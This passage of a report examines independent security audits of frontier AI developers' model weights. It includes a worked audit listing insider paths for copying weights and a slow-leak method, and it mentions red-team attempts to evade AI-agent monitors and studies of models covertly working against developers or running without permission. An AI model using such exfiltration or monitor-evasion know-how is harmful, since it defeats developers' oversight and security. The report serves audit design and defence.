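| SL3 ratings in the *Financial Times* | None at Anthropic, by its own account; unclear at OpenAI | RAND is a nonprofit, if it was the reviewer | Protection of weights at two companies | Full reviews not public | Unknown |
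| Gladstone AI, 2024 | Meetings with insiders | Advises US agencies | Defences against espionage at several companies | Findings reached the press | None known |
| Thiergart, 2025 | Informal contact with developers | Co-leads a task force that needs their cooperation | Industry-wide estimate for weights and data centres | Spoke publicly; gave no company's level | One talk |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Public documents and voluntary survey answers | Experts without conflicts of interest; the institute has policy views | Safety in general; almost nothing on guarding weights | Full | Fourth edition |
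| METR, February to March 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Relies on working relationships | AI agents running without permission | No company veto; companies could redact facts or leave silently | METR tentatively planned another for late 2026 |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | 11 weeks of interviews and internal data | No payment; free use of models | Speed of AI research | Conclusions free; most of the key evidence redacted | Follows earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
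| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI asked for the study and set its limits | Models' behaviour during one week | 91 pages published | One incident |

No published review appears to have used inside access to verify how well a frontier developer protects its model weights. The reviewers who tried to judge this had little or no access, and those with the best access were studying other questions.

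The closest published work may be METR's attempts to get past the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. These exercises test a real internal control that could help catch an agent trying to copy a model. But a human spy might never trigger a monitor built to watch AI agents, and a good result would not show how many copies of the weights exist or who can access them.

Confidential reviews may well exist. OpenAI lists independent audits among its security controls, Anthropic's 2025 policy called for tests by expert attackers, and firms such as Irregular sell security assessments to AI developers. A regulator or large customer can ask to read the results. Until someone outside the company does, the public cannot know what the reviewers examined or whether the developer acted on the findings.

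Secrecy alone doesn't explain why no such review has been published. Anthropic let METR spend 11 weeks with data that Anthropic considered valuable to competitors, then let METR publish its conclusions without most of the evidence. A security reviewer could work under similar terms, publishing the level of security a company had reached against each type of attacker while keeping the details of its defences private. METR's staff specialise in what AI models can do, so the developer would need other reviewers who know how to break into networks and buildings.

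## Planning an independent audit

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed with the White House to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audit. The audit's usefulness therefore depends on its contract, which determines what the auditor examines, which standard applies, what access the auditor has, and what the auditor may publish.

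### Choosing the claim, the standard and the auditor

A claim is worth auditing if it matters, could be false, and can't be checked by outsiders. For example, whether a criminal gang could steal Anthropic's model weights is still an open question, and answering it requires inside access. Paying an auditor to determine whether a state could steal them would waste money, because the company already concedes that one could.

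A developer that chooses by itself which claims to audit will tend to pick ones it expects to pass. A board committee, a regulator or a large customer can add others, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope in response to what they find. They also warn that accurate findings about one part of a company can give a wrong picture of the whole. One of their examples is a developer whose public API is well defended but whose training systems and weight stores are far more exposed.

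The simplest standard to audit against is the developer's own published policy. This tests whether the company told the public the truth, but a company with a weak policy can pass easily. RAND's SL3 benchmark ties the result to a type of attacker but leaves gaps that the auditor must fill by judgement. NIST's catalogue of controls is very detailed and familiar to auditors, but a company can satisfy much of it without protecting its model weights well. For a frontier developer, it makes sense to check first whether the company follows its own policy and then compare its practices with RAND's benchmark.

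No single kind of firm has all the skills an audit needs. Accountants can gather and document evidence, penetration testers can break into systems, and nonprofits such as METR understand how AI models behave. Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the result. The lead auditor should own no shares in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the findings. Other professions start to worry about independence when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that this limit may have to be higher for AI auditors because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

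Developers still choose their own assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators instead. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the White House deal and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, but Desai runs an assessment firm that has certified Anthropic and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who may audit.

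### How much assurance to ask for

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion, one after three weeks of reading documents and the other after a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 so that readers could tell such audits apart. A higher level means more confidence in the findings, whether they are favorable or not.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | Resistance to deception | Rough cost | Feasible when |
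|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query access to versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Very little; the auditor takes most company statements at face value | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper technical access, samples of logs, past incidents, unredacted safety arguments, staff in several departments | Catches sloppiness and selective evidence, but assumes no active deception | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
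| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including relevant internal messages | Catches most concealment, but not collusion by several parties or tampered monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Designed to catch a rich company that is determined to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

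Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the last two dates depend on heavy investment starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it and can use it to find glaring gaps that a company's self-assessment might leave out. They admit some professions wouldn't count it as an audit.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends that the most advanced developers reach AI Assurance Level 2 (AAL-2) soon. This group might mean any company whose best system in the past year came within three months of the state of the art. A mistaken audit would have worse consequences at these companies, and at AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. The paper doesn't recommend a higher level yet because AAL-3 looks very difficult at best today, and AAL-4 looks infeasible.

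AAL-1 is nearly useless for assessing the security of model weights. Querying a model won't show an auditor who could copy it, and a few interviews won't reveal a forgotten backup. An auditor concerned about theft should therefore start at AAL-2. A company with Anthropic's cash can easily afford this, so the main obstacles are staff time and the need for secrecy.

AAL-2 still has a serious gap. An audit at that level can find a copy of the weights that the company has lost track of, but probably not one that somebody is hiding.

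The pilots since January have mostly concerned how models behave and how fast research is moving. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in time and access, but only for one question. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but finds it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

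None of this tests who could steal the weights. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, may try something broader. It doesn't aim to become a regular auditor, but in *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits. No results appear to be public yet.

### Agreeing access and publication rights

The contract should list what the auditor can demand. For a security claim, that means permission lists exported from the live systems while the auditor watches, logs for the whole period, staff records, the internal incident register, and interviews without a manager in the room. The contract should also say what happens if the company refuses a request. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

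Publication terms have varied widely within a single year, even for the same reviewer. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR. Anthropic did not veto or redact any of it. By November, METR was allowed to tell readers about any redactions.

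If a company can veto the publication of reviews, a favourable review is weak evidence even when it is honest and the veto was not used, because readers don't know how many other reviews the company blocked.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI are better. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential facts, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Under a more unusual condition, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so. This condition could matter a lot in a security audit, because auditors often learn about problems such as a forgotten server from an engineer's passing remark. They would then need time to find the server themselves.

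The company and the auditor can avoid most arguments about wording by agreeing in advance that the verdict on each claim will be "true", "false", or "not established". The company could then ask the auditor to remove details that would help an attacker, but not to remove the verdict.

### A worked audit: "no single person can copy the weights"

The developer and all the results in this example are invented. The developer's best model takes up 2 terabytes, and the developer has told customers that no single person can copy the weights.

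The auditor first has to decide what the sentence means. "Person" should cover employees, suppliers' staff, and any AI agents or automated accounts they can instruct. "Copy" should include a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, which would take up half a terabyte. "The weights" should include checkpoints saved during training and any specially tuned versions. "Single" means acting without anyone else's informed approval.

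Next comes a list of every path to the weights.

| Path | Who might use it alone | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the main store | Anyone with permission | The permission list from the live system |
| Granting oneself permission | Administrators and on-call staff with emergency access | Every change to permissions in the past six months |
| Checkpoints from training | The researchers who ran the job | Each training run, matched to the files it saved |
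| Backups and retired disks | Storage staff | Backup schedules, and destruction records by serial number |
| Servers that answer customers | Engineers who can inspect a running machine | Whether a crash file would contain weights, and where it would go |
| Software that moves the weights | Engineers who can change it | Whether anyone can approve and release their own change |
| The cloud provider's systems | The provider's technicians | The provider's access logs, and who holds the encryption keys |
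| Automated accounts and AI agents | Anyone who can instruct them | What each account can do, and who controls it |

The auditor starts with the company's own list, but also searches all storage for very large files and compares the training records with the contents of the approved stores. If the records list 212 saved checkpoints and the stores hold 209, somebody has to account for the other three.

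The auditor then compares accounts with staff records. Suppose 71 accounts can read the weights or grant themselves permission to do so. Of these, 46 belong to current employees, three belong to former employees, and 22 are automated. The three former employees' accounts are an obvious failure, but the automated accounts may be worse. If an engineer can request access through an automated account and approve the request from a personal account, the software treats one person as two. The auditor therefore has to trace each account to the person who controls it and check whether anyone can both request and approve access.

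The company recorded 1,800 approvals in six months. The auditor should search all of them for requests that people approved themselves or made after the access had happened. A single bad approval could refute the claim, and if there were two, a random sample of 60 would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including either. Sampling is still useful for what a search can't detect. The auditor can ask the approvers in 60 cases what they approved and why. If most of them can't remember, and the typical approval took eight seconds, the second person isn't providing a real check.

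Next, the auditor tries to steal a dummy file that stands in for the weights. The company creates a file of the same size and format, fills it with random numbers, and gives it the same labels, permissions and monitoring as the real weights. Testers use the accounts of a researcher, a storage administrator and so on, each working alone, and try to move the file to a machine that the auditor controls. One executive and a few others know about the test, but the people who watch the alarms don't. Somebody also has to confirm that the testers' tools can't reach outside systems, given how the model tests of summer 2026 went wrong.

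One attempt should be slow. Sending the half-terabyte copy out over 60 days, at about 8 gigabytes a day, would take less than 1 megabit per second and might look like ordinary traffic.

| Attempt | Did the file get out? | Alarm | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher uses ordinary tools | No | After 2 minutes | Supports it |
| Administrator grants themselves access and takes the compressed copy | Yes, in just under 7 minutes | After 6 minutes | Refutes it |
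| Engineer changes the software that moves the weights | No, the change waited for a second approver | None needed | Supports it |
| Slow leak | 33 gigabytes in four days, when the test ended | None | Unresolved; the company must show what would have stopped the rest |
| Cloud technician | Not tested, because the provider refused | None | Unresolved |

The administrator's attempt refutes the company's claim that nobody acting alone could copy the weights, even though the alarm worked. The alarm left less than a minute to cut the connection. A company that can rely on its alarms could instead make the weaker claim that it would notice such an attempt, and have an auditor check that.

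The auditor could also refute the claim without any test by finding one person who controls both sides of an approval, or a usable copy in an unlisted place that one person can reach. Careless approvals by a second person would not strictly refute the claim, but they would remove most of its value, so the auditor should insist on the word "informed" at the start. Collusion between two employees would not refute it either, because the company never promised to stop it. If every attempt had failed, the auditor could say that the claim held for the paths tested on those dates.

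### Reporting and follow-up

The full findings amount to instructions for stealing the model, so few people should see them. Brundage and colleagues would give the complete report to the board and the relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair. In this example it might read:

> We tested the claim that no single person could copy the weights of the company's most capable model. It was false in September. The company has since fixed the weaknesses that made copying possible, and our repeated attempts failed. We could not establish whether the claim holds for every supplier.

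The summary lets customers learn that the company's earlier statement was wrong without revealing much of use to a thief. It should normally wait for the repairs, but with a time limit, because otherwise a company could hide a bad result by never fixing the problem. If the limit were, say, 90 days, the company would have to either repair the weakness by then or see the verdict published while the weakness remains. Publishing before the repair carries some risk, though a capable attacker will already assume that weaknesses exist.

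The follow-up should repeat the failed tests and add new ones, since a company may fix only the specific problems the auditor tested for and leave related ones. If the auditor revises the findings, readers should be able to see what changed. METR published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences.

Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest an in-depth security review once or twice a year, and certificates that lapse when something important changes. For a developer's security, such changes would include a new data centre, a new cloud provider, a different approval system or a new top model. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is less of a problem for security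 than for testing what a model can do, because the methods for auditing permission lists and storage are older and more settled.

### The auditor as a new way in

The main objection to deep access is that a spy who can't breach the developer's security might try to steal the auditor's findings from a laptop instead. By the end of the worked audit, the auditor has a record of every path to the weights, with the weak ones marked.

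*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, sorts the dangers of giving outsiders access into seven categories. Somebody could use an outsider's access to steal a model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or get past its safeguards. Outsiders could also expose secrets by accident, lose their login details or keep access after their work ends. The paper draws on 39 experts and rates each danger for six types of access, from sending a model queries to working on the computing infrastructure. Google supported the project and, like any developer, has an interest in how much outsiders may see.

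The paper deals with evaluators who test models. An auditor of weight security needs different access, which is safer in one respect because it doesn't have to include the weights. In the worked audit, the auditor needed permission lists, logs and a dummy file, and nobody opened the real weights. The auditor's login should therefore not be able to read the weights at all. The information that needs guarding is the audit's record of security weaknesses.

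Hurel and colleagues base their safeguards on principles such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and assuming a breach will happen. Brundage and colleagues suggest measures such as on-site work and divided teams. All of these safeguards limit the audit in some way.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What the audit loses |
|---|---|---|
| Work on site, on the company's monitored devices | Evidence leaving the building | The company can watch and guess the next test; auditors can't easily recheck evidence later |
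| Graded access, matched to each question | One stolen login exposing everything | The chance to come across a problem nobody thought to ask about |
| Access that expires | A forgotten account staying open | Slow tests and return visits need fresh permission |
| Separate teams for separate systems | Any one auditor holding the whole map | Somebody who notices that two small weaknesses add up to a large one |
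| Vetting of auditors | A planted spy | Time and candidates, especially people with no ties to the industry or government |
| Cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware | The auditor seeing the data at all | Anything that nobody has built a proof for |

Working on site is the best of these arrangements because the auditor can make up for much of what is lost. Choosing samples at random on the day stops the company from preparing for them. The evidence can stay in the company's vault while the auditor keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change. Dividing the work among auditors is riskier, and at least the lead auditor should see everything.

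The cryptographic approach would remove most of the conflict if it worked at full scale, although a proof can't cover a copy that nobody knows about. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations inside sealed chips that protect both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in real use.

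The objection is strongest when one firm audits several developers. A break-in at that firm could expose all of them, much as one tester's mistake affected both Anthropic and Meta. Developers can reasonably require an auditor to pass a security test before starting. But the objection doesn't justify refusing audits. The invented company already trusts 46 employees with accounts that can reach the weights, and four vetted auditors who can't read the weights would add much less risk than those accounts.

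### Internal audit, industry practice and Anthropic's rules

Developers can also check their own security, or invite outsiders on their own terms. An internal audit team has permanent access, knows the systems and doesn't require sharing secrets with another outside party. It can review permissions every week, while an outside auditor might come once a year. To be of much use, it should report to the board rather than to the security chief whose work it checks.

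For its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risks, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to METR and to an internal Stress-Testing Team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The internal team can catch errors as well as METR can, but its members' pay and careers depend on the company, so Brundage and colleagues don't accept internal audit alone as independent assurance.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three uses of outside assessors. Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests, by repeating them or examining the methods and reasoning. Robustness means testing with the assessors' own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or extra staff. The report covers tests of models and explicitly excludes broader auditing, but the same distinction can be applied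 to audits of how the weights are protected. Rerunning the company's permission search is confirmation, while building a separate list of paths to the weights and trying to steal a dummy file is robustness. A specialist who helps the security team design its tests is providing supplementation, and shouldn't then be presented publicly as an independent check on that team.

The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments complement internal processes but can't replace them. This is right, although the Forum is the developers' own industry body. The Forum also acknowledges that reviewing documents has limits, because they describe how a company intends a system to work, which may not be how it works in practice.

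Anthropic's rules are the most detailed of these arrangements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an outside review of a risk report if Anthropic itself has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also ask for a review at any time, and Anthropic must then arrange one, in public or in private.

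The terms are strong once a review begins. The trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Between them, the reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. They can't reveal confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

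The trust did not ask for a review of the August 2026 report, and Zvi Mowshowitz wants it to ask for one next time. METR did review two sections, but its reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, had only the report to work from. METR's longer study was about the speed of research.

Even a review under the full rules would not have been a security audit. Anthropic requires its reviewers to be experts in testing what models can do, and asks them to judge a document. They could find that the report overstates a control, but the rules do not require them to pose as an administrator and try to steal the file.

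| Check | What it does well | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Frequent checks by people who know the systems | A verdict from somebody the company doesn't employ |
| Confirmation by outsiders | Finds errors in the developer's own tests | A search for what those tests never covered |
| Robustness testing by outsiders | Finds weaknesses the developer missed | A complete list of copies and accounts |
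| Supplementation | Adds scarce skills | Any independent check |
| Review under Anthropic's rules | Judges the report and its redactions, with freedom to criticise | Tests of the systems the report describes |
| Independent audit at AAL-2 | Checks claims against direct evidence | Daily monitoring, or protection against a company that lies |

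## Evidence from other industries on whether audits work

A well-planned audit is useless if the auditor won't report bad news. Outside audits of frontier developers are too new to show how often auditors fail to report it, so the evidence has to come from industries that have used auditors for longer, such as manufacturing, finance and defence contracting.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

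The strongest evidence is a randomised experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers and the state's environmental regulator changed the audit rules for half of the plants and kept the existing rules for the rest.

Under the old rules, which dated from 1996, each highly polluting plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's water and air, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants paid about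 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have these audits. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly put 233 plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
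- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- From the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

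Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of airborne particle readings at these plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

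The next table covers all the pollutants. Its percentages follow from the estimates that Duflo and colleagues published.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Share of the auditors' passes that could have been correct, at most | 66% | 92% |

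The new rules cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules than at the others. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties, which gave plants only slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one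 and a half times the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy and re-checking audits both helped. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors at plants under the old rules became more accurate after a surprise re-check. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

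### What makes factory inspectors report more violations

Clothing brands and other buyers use audits to check working conditions at their suppliers. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, summarise their analysis of nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, and when the audit team had visited that supplier before. Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer, as did all-male teams. According to the campaign group Human Rights Watch, one large auditing firm carried out all the audits, in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006, so differences between firms can't explain the pattern.

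The study was observational, so a low count of violations could reflect a good factory or a lenient auditor. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have fixed its problems before the team returned. But the finding on payment agrees with the one from Gujarat. The finding on repeat visits suggests a risk for AI, where METR has reviewed Anthropic several times. A returning reviewer can check whether the company fixed earlier problems but may also become more lenient. Adding a new reviewer to the team each time would keep most of the benefit and reduce the risk.

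Auditors also told Human Rights Watch that clients had asked them to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones orally or in separate emails. Anyone who read only the final report would have missed these findings.

Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) documents efforts to deceive auditors in the clothing industries of India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Recruiters sometimes hide abuses from the factory as well, so a manager can unknowingly give an auditor a false answer. An AI developer could do the same if its cloud provider or data-labelling contractor had misled it, which is a reason to audit those suppliers directly.

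### Self-assessment by US defence contractors

The closest comparison in security is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, a US Defense Department programme. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, the department relies on about 200,000 companies. Those that handle sensitive but unclassified government information have to meet 110 security requirements. For years the department mostly took contractors' word that they did.

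In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General examined whether contractors were protecting this information. It chose 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and assessed the controls at nine of them. According to GAO, the office found that contractors did not implement the requirements consistently. The office published five audit reports on such failures between 2018 and 2023. The department created CMMC in 2020 to check compliance, using outside assessors for many of the companies.

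The 2019 sample was too small and not random enough to give a failure rate for the industry. There appears to be no official comparison of contractors' self-assessed scores with inspectors' scores for the same companies, although that would be the most direct evidence of how far to trust a self-assessment.

Survey evidence is rougher. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) covers a poll of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to them. Their average self-assessed score rose from 33 to 51 out of 110 in a year, while the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89 to 65 per cent. The prospect of an outside assessment may have made contractors check their own scores more carefully, which would be a benefit of audits even before they take place.

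MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that 63 per cent of surveyed contractors who had been through an outside assessment said they passed on their first attempt. Nearly all had hired help to prepare. Up to 37 per cent therefore failed at least once, even though companies that volunteer early are probably better prepared than most.

The requirement for outside assessments was due to widen on 10 November 2026. In the press release *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) announced on 13 July that it was suspending the expansion. Contractors still have to assess themselves, and the government will inspect some of them. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advises that officials can't require third-party certification in contracts during the suspension.

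The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed prohibitive costs and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", MeriTalk reported. In March, GAO had already found that the department had not assessed or documented how it would cope if there were too few private assessors. Experts said the programme needed thousands of assessors but had around 100, Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*. The DoD Office of Inspector General had also found that the department had no process for verifying that the accreditation body authorised only qualified assessors.

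The evidence on cost is less clear. In CyberSheath's survey, 77 per cent of contractors said their compliance budget was about right or more than enough. But companies that had already given up defence work because of the cost would not have been in the survey.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) says that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its review and that over half supported the suspension. The responses came from contractors affected by the programme, who have an interest in avoiding inspections. Davies wants the scheme to rely less on assessments made at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) says that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

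The department stopped the programme before its main test, so the suspension doesn't show that outside assessments fail to improve security. It does show that a shortage of auditors can make an otherwise reasonable requirement unworkable. The AI companies' pledge to hire auditors by the end of 2026 could run into the same problem. There are far fewer companies to audit, but the skills needed are much rarer.

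### When an audited company fails

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Checking that a company has the cash it reports is central to a financial audit, and EY's audits got this wrong. The *Financial Times* reported that for more than three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money that Wirecard claimed to hold there, and had relied instead on documents from a trustee and Wirecard.

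The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had inspected at least two of the factories against a code on working conditions, but the organization behind the code said afterwards that its audits did not cover the building's structure. A foreign buyer who saw that a factory had passed could easily have assumed that it was safe to work in.

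These failures need different remedies. EY needed to get its evidence directly from the bank. The Rana Plaza auditors needed a wider scope, because a more careful check of working hours would not have found the cracks. At the least, their results needed a warning that nobody had checked the structure. The cause is less clear at Target, which passed its payment-card assessment weeks before thieves began stealing card data. The assessor may have missed something, or the pass may have been correct on the day and out of date soon afterwards.

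### Who should select, pay, re-check and publish

The evidence is better for some rules of independence than for others.

| Decision | What the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence | A version for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Somebody other than the audited company | Good, but only as part of the Gujarat package | A regulator chooses from an approved list |
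| Who pays | A central pool, or the people who rely on the result | The Gujarat package, supported by factory audits and credit ratings | Developers pay into a fund that hires the auditors |
| Who re-checks | A separate team, unannounced, on a random sample | The Gujarat package, with some separate hints | Another team repeats one test in five |
| Who may publish | An auditor whose client can't delete findings | Weak; mostly auditors' own accounts | The full verdict reaches the board or regulator when it reaches management |

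The size of the fee matters as well as its source. In Gujarat, a price well below the cost of the work was a sign that the auditor had not done all of it. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderate-assurance AI audit at $1 million or more, so a customer should be suspicious of one priced at $100,000.

Evidence from credit ratings also supports the rule on payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

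Re-checks are fairly cheap because they don't have to cover everything. Suppose an auditor invents five results, and another team repeats each test with a probability of 20 per cent. The chance that the team repeats at least one of the five tests is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. For ten invented results, it is 89 per cent. An auditor who could lose a licence therefore has a strong reason not to invent results.

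In the Gujarat experiment, audit reports went to the plants and the regulator, so the results don't show whether the public should see such reports. The results depended on accurate readings reaching a regulator that could punish plants. Where no such body exists, publishing the reports is a substitute because customers and investors can react to them.

### Whether the lessons transfer to AI

The Gujarat experiment covered 473 plants, and the state had around 40 audit firms, so a firm that lost one client could find another. Only six companies signed the White House agreement, and an auditor who offends one of them may lose a sixth of the market. A small market can also encourage careful auditing, because everyone soon hears about a careless auditor. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but they think recent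 US history shows that concern for reputation isn't enough without oversight.

Central payment of auditors would be easy to apply to AI. Random selection would not work as well, because if four firms are qualified and two have conflicts of interest, only two remain to choose from. A regulator could still choose the auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as one certainly would with a frontier developer's systems. Changing auditors every two or three years would be a sensible compromise between this need and the evidence on repeat visits.

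Re-checking an auditor's results would work for only some parts of AI security. Just as a second technician can measure a chimney again ten days later, a second security team can check how many accounts can read the model weights or try again to smuggle out a dummy file. But no such measurement would settle whether an intelligence service could break in. Developers also change their systems so often that a different result two weeks later might not mean the auditor made a mistake. The second team would therefore need saved copies of the logs and permission lists that the auditor used.

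AI security audits lack feedback on their accuracy, which is the hardest difference to overcome. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a plant's pollution on any day, but a theft of model weights may never be discovered. A lenient security auditor could therefore keep a good reputation for years, as EY did while auditing Wirecard.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution from the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need this in Gujarat because pollution varies naturally, but it would suit AI. A regulator could have a few trusted employees hide ten dummy weight files in the company's storage before the audit. If the auditor found eight of them and four real copies that the company had lost track of, the total number of lost copies would be roughly 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5, so one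 would probably still be missing. This estimate would be too low if the real copies were harder to find than the dummies. Even so, the regulator would learn how thorough the auditor was within weeks, without waiting for a disaster.

### The case that audits give false comfort

Sceptics argue that audits become paperwork exercises that companies learn to pass, and that customers and regulators relax once a company passes. Plenty of evidence from other industries supports them. Gujarat had run its audit system for 13 years before the experiment, yet auditors under the old rules reported only about a third as many violations as the re-checks found. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Under both the old and new rules, plants also knew in advance when auditors would visit, and could have run their filters harder that day.

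The danger may be greater in AI. A developer could use a narrow audit to argue against regulation, or to reassure the public about a model that a state could still steal. Preparing for the audit would also take time that security engineers might otherwise spend looking for stray copies of the weights.

Defenders of audits can reply that sceptics are mostly describing audits that the audited company buys for itself. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported far more honestly when someone other than the audited company chose them, paid them and checked their work. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) also identifies conditions under which factory audits are more likely to accompany better labour standards. Abolishing audits would leave customers with self-assessments, and a third of the surveyed defence contractors don't fully trust their own.

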